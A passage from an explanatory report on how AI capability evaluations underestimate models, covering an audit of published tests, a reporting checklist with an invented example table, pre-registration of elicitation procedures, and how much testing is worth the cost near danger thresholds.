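The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers had to estimate the test date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Estimated dates may have made the gap look too large, or researchers who report their dates may be more likely to test recent models. Either way, the typical paper tested a model that was behind the frontier.

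An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about particular models. A reader could easily take a failure by an old model, tested without reasoning or tools, as evidence that no AI system can do the task. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the tests with better models or set-ups, so their audit can't show how many of these conclusions are wrong.

They illustrate how small disadvantages might add up. If nine features of a test each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, only 39% remains. Real effects are not independent, since more reasoning can partly make up for a missing tool. Some of the published comparisons they use also changed both the model and the set-up. The calculation therefore shows why leaving out details can matter, but it is not an estimate of how much the typical paper underestimates AI.

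### What to report about a sub-question test

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting the model and its settings. Under PREP-Eval, evaluators define their goals, design the test and register a plan before they collect results. They can change the plan later, but they must record and explain each change. Researchers in medicine and psychology pre-register their studies to make it harder to report only the analyses that gave the result they wanted.

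Elicitation is hard to plan in advance because evaluators don't yet know which prompt will work. They can solve this by registering the procedure for choosing a prompt instead of the prompt itself. For example, they could state that they will try up to 10 prompts on 50 development questions, choose the one with the highest score, and run it once on 200 new questions.

Together with the controls for a fair comparison, the two proposals suggest six things that every report of such a test should state, although neither proposal is specifically about sub-questions. The right-hand column gives an invented example for model A.

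| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts | The full instructions and worked examples for every condition, including direct prompting |
| Author of the sub-questions | Model A wrote them all; a researcher wrote the two worked examples |
| Token budget | Up to 2,000 tokens per question in each condition, counting repeated instructions; the scaffold used 900 on average |
| Attempts | One per question with the scaffold; one and then three with direct prompting |
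| Selection rule | The most common of the three direct answers counted; the researchers chose the scaffold's prompt on 50 separate questions |
| Direct baseline | 40% with one attempt and 55% with three, with the model's usual reasoning on |

With these details, a reader could compare the scaffold's score with the stronger baseline and see that nobody supplied the sub-questions. The second row shows whether the model or a human expert broke the problem down. Without the last row, the reader couldn't rule out that the whole gain came from comparing a reasoning model with the same model with reasoning turned off.

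The report should also give the exact model version and test date, and describe any prompts that didn't work. If the full prompts could help someone cause harm, the evaluators can give them to a trusted reviewer and publish a description instead.

### How much elicitation is worth the cost

The target in METR's guidelines is the amount of work a small, experienced team could do in a month. Much of that work is reading failed runs and deciding what went wrong. METR's time-horizon tests usually take at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and tasks need repairs. They could also use about 8 billion tokens, if about 1,000 runs each used the full budget of 8 million.

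Sub-question prompts take far less work to try than a complicated scaffold or fine-tuning, especially if the model asks and answers all the sub-questions in one reply. An evaluator could test one on a small development set in an afternoon and drop it if the score didn't improve. It makes sense to try this first, even though the strongest reasoning models may gain little.

The value of further elicitation depends on how close the model is to the danger threshold. If the threshold is 70% and a model scores 5% after basic elicitation, its score would have to rise by 65 points to change the decision. A model that scores 60% would need only 10 more. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar approach, in which developers start with part of a benchmark and run the rest if the first results are close to a level of concern. This saves effort, but it can fail if a bad set-up caused the low score.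 Evaluators should therefore check for spurious failures before concluding that a model is far from the threshold.

Whether more testing justifies a delay also depends on the possible harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability that the first tests missed, and another month of work would have a 50% chance of finding it. The extra month has a 5% chance of changing the decision. That may not justify a delay if the ability would only help with minor fraud and the company can withdraw the model. The delay would be much easier to justify if the ability could help someone build a biological weapon, or if the company were about to publish the model's weights.

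Sometimes evaluators run out of time before they reach a satisfactory stopping point. METR had only a short time to test OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, and small changes to the scaffold were still producing large gains near the end. Many of the remaining failures also looked fixable, so METR said it could not confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do.
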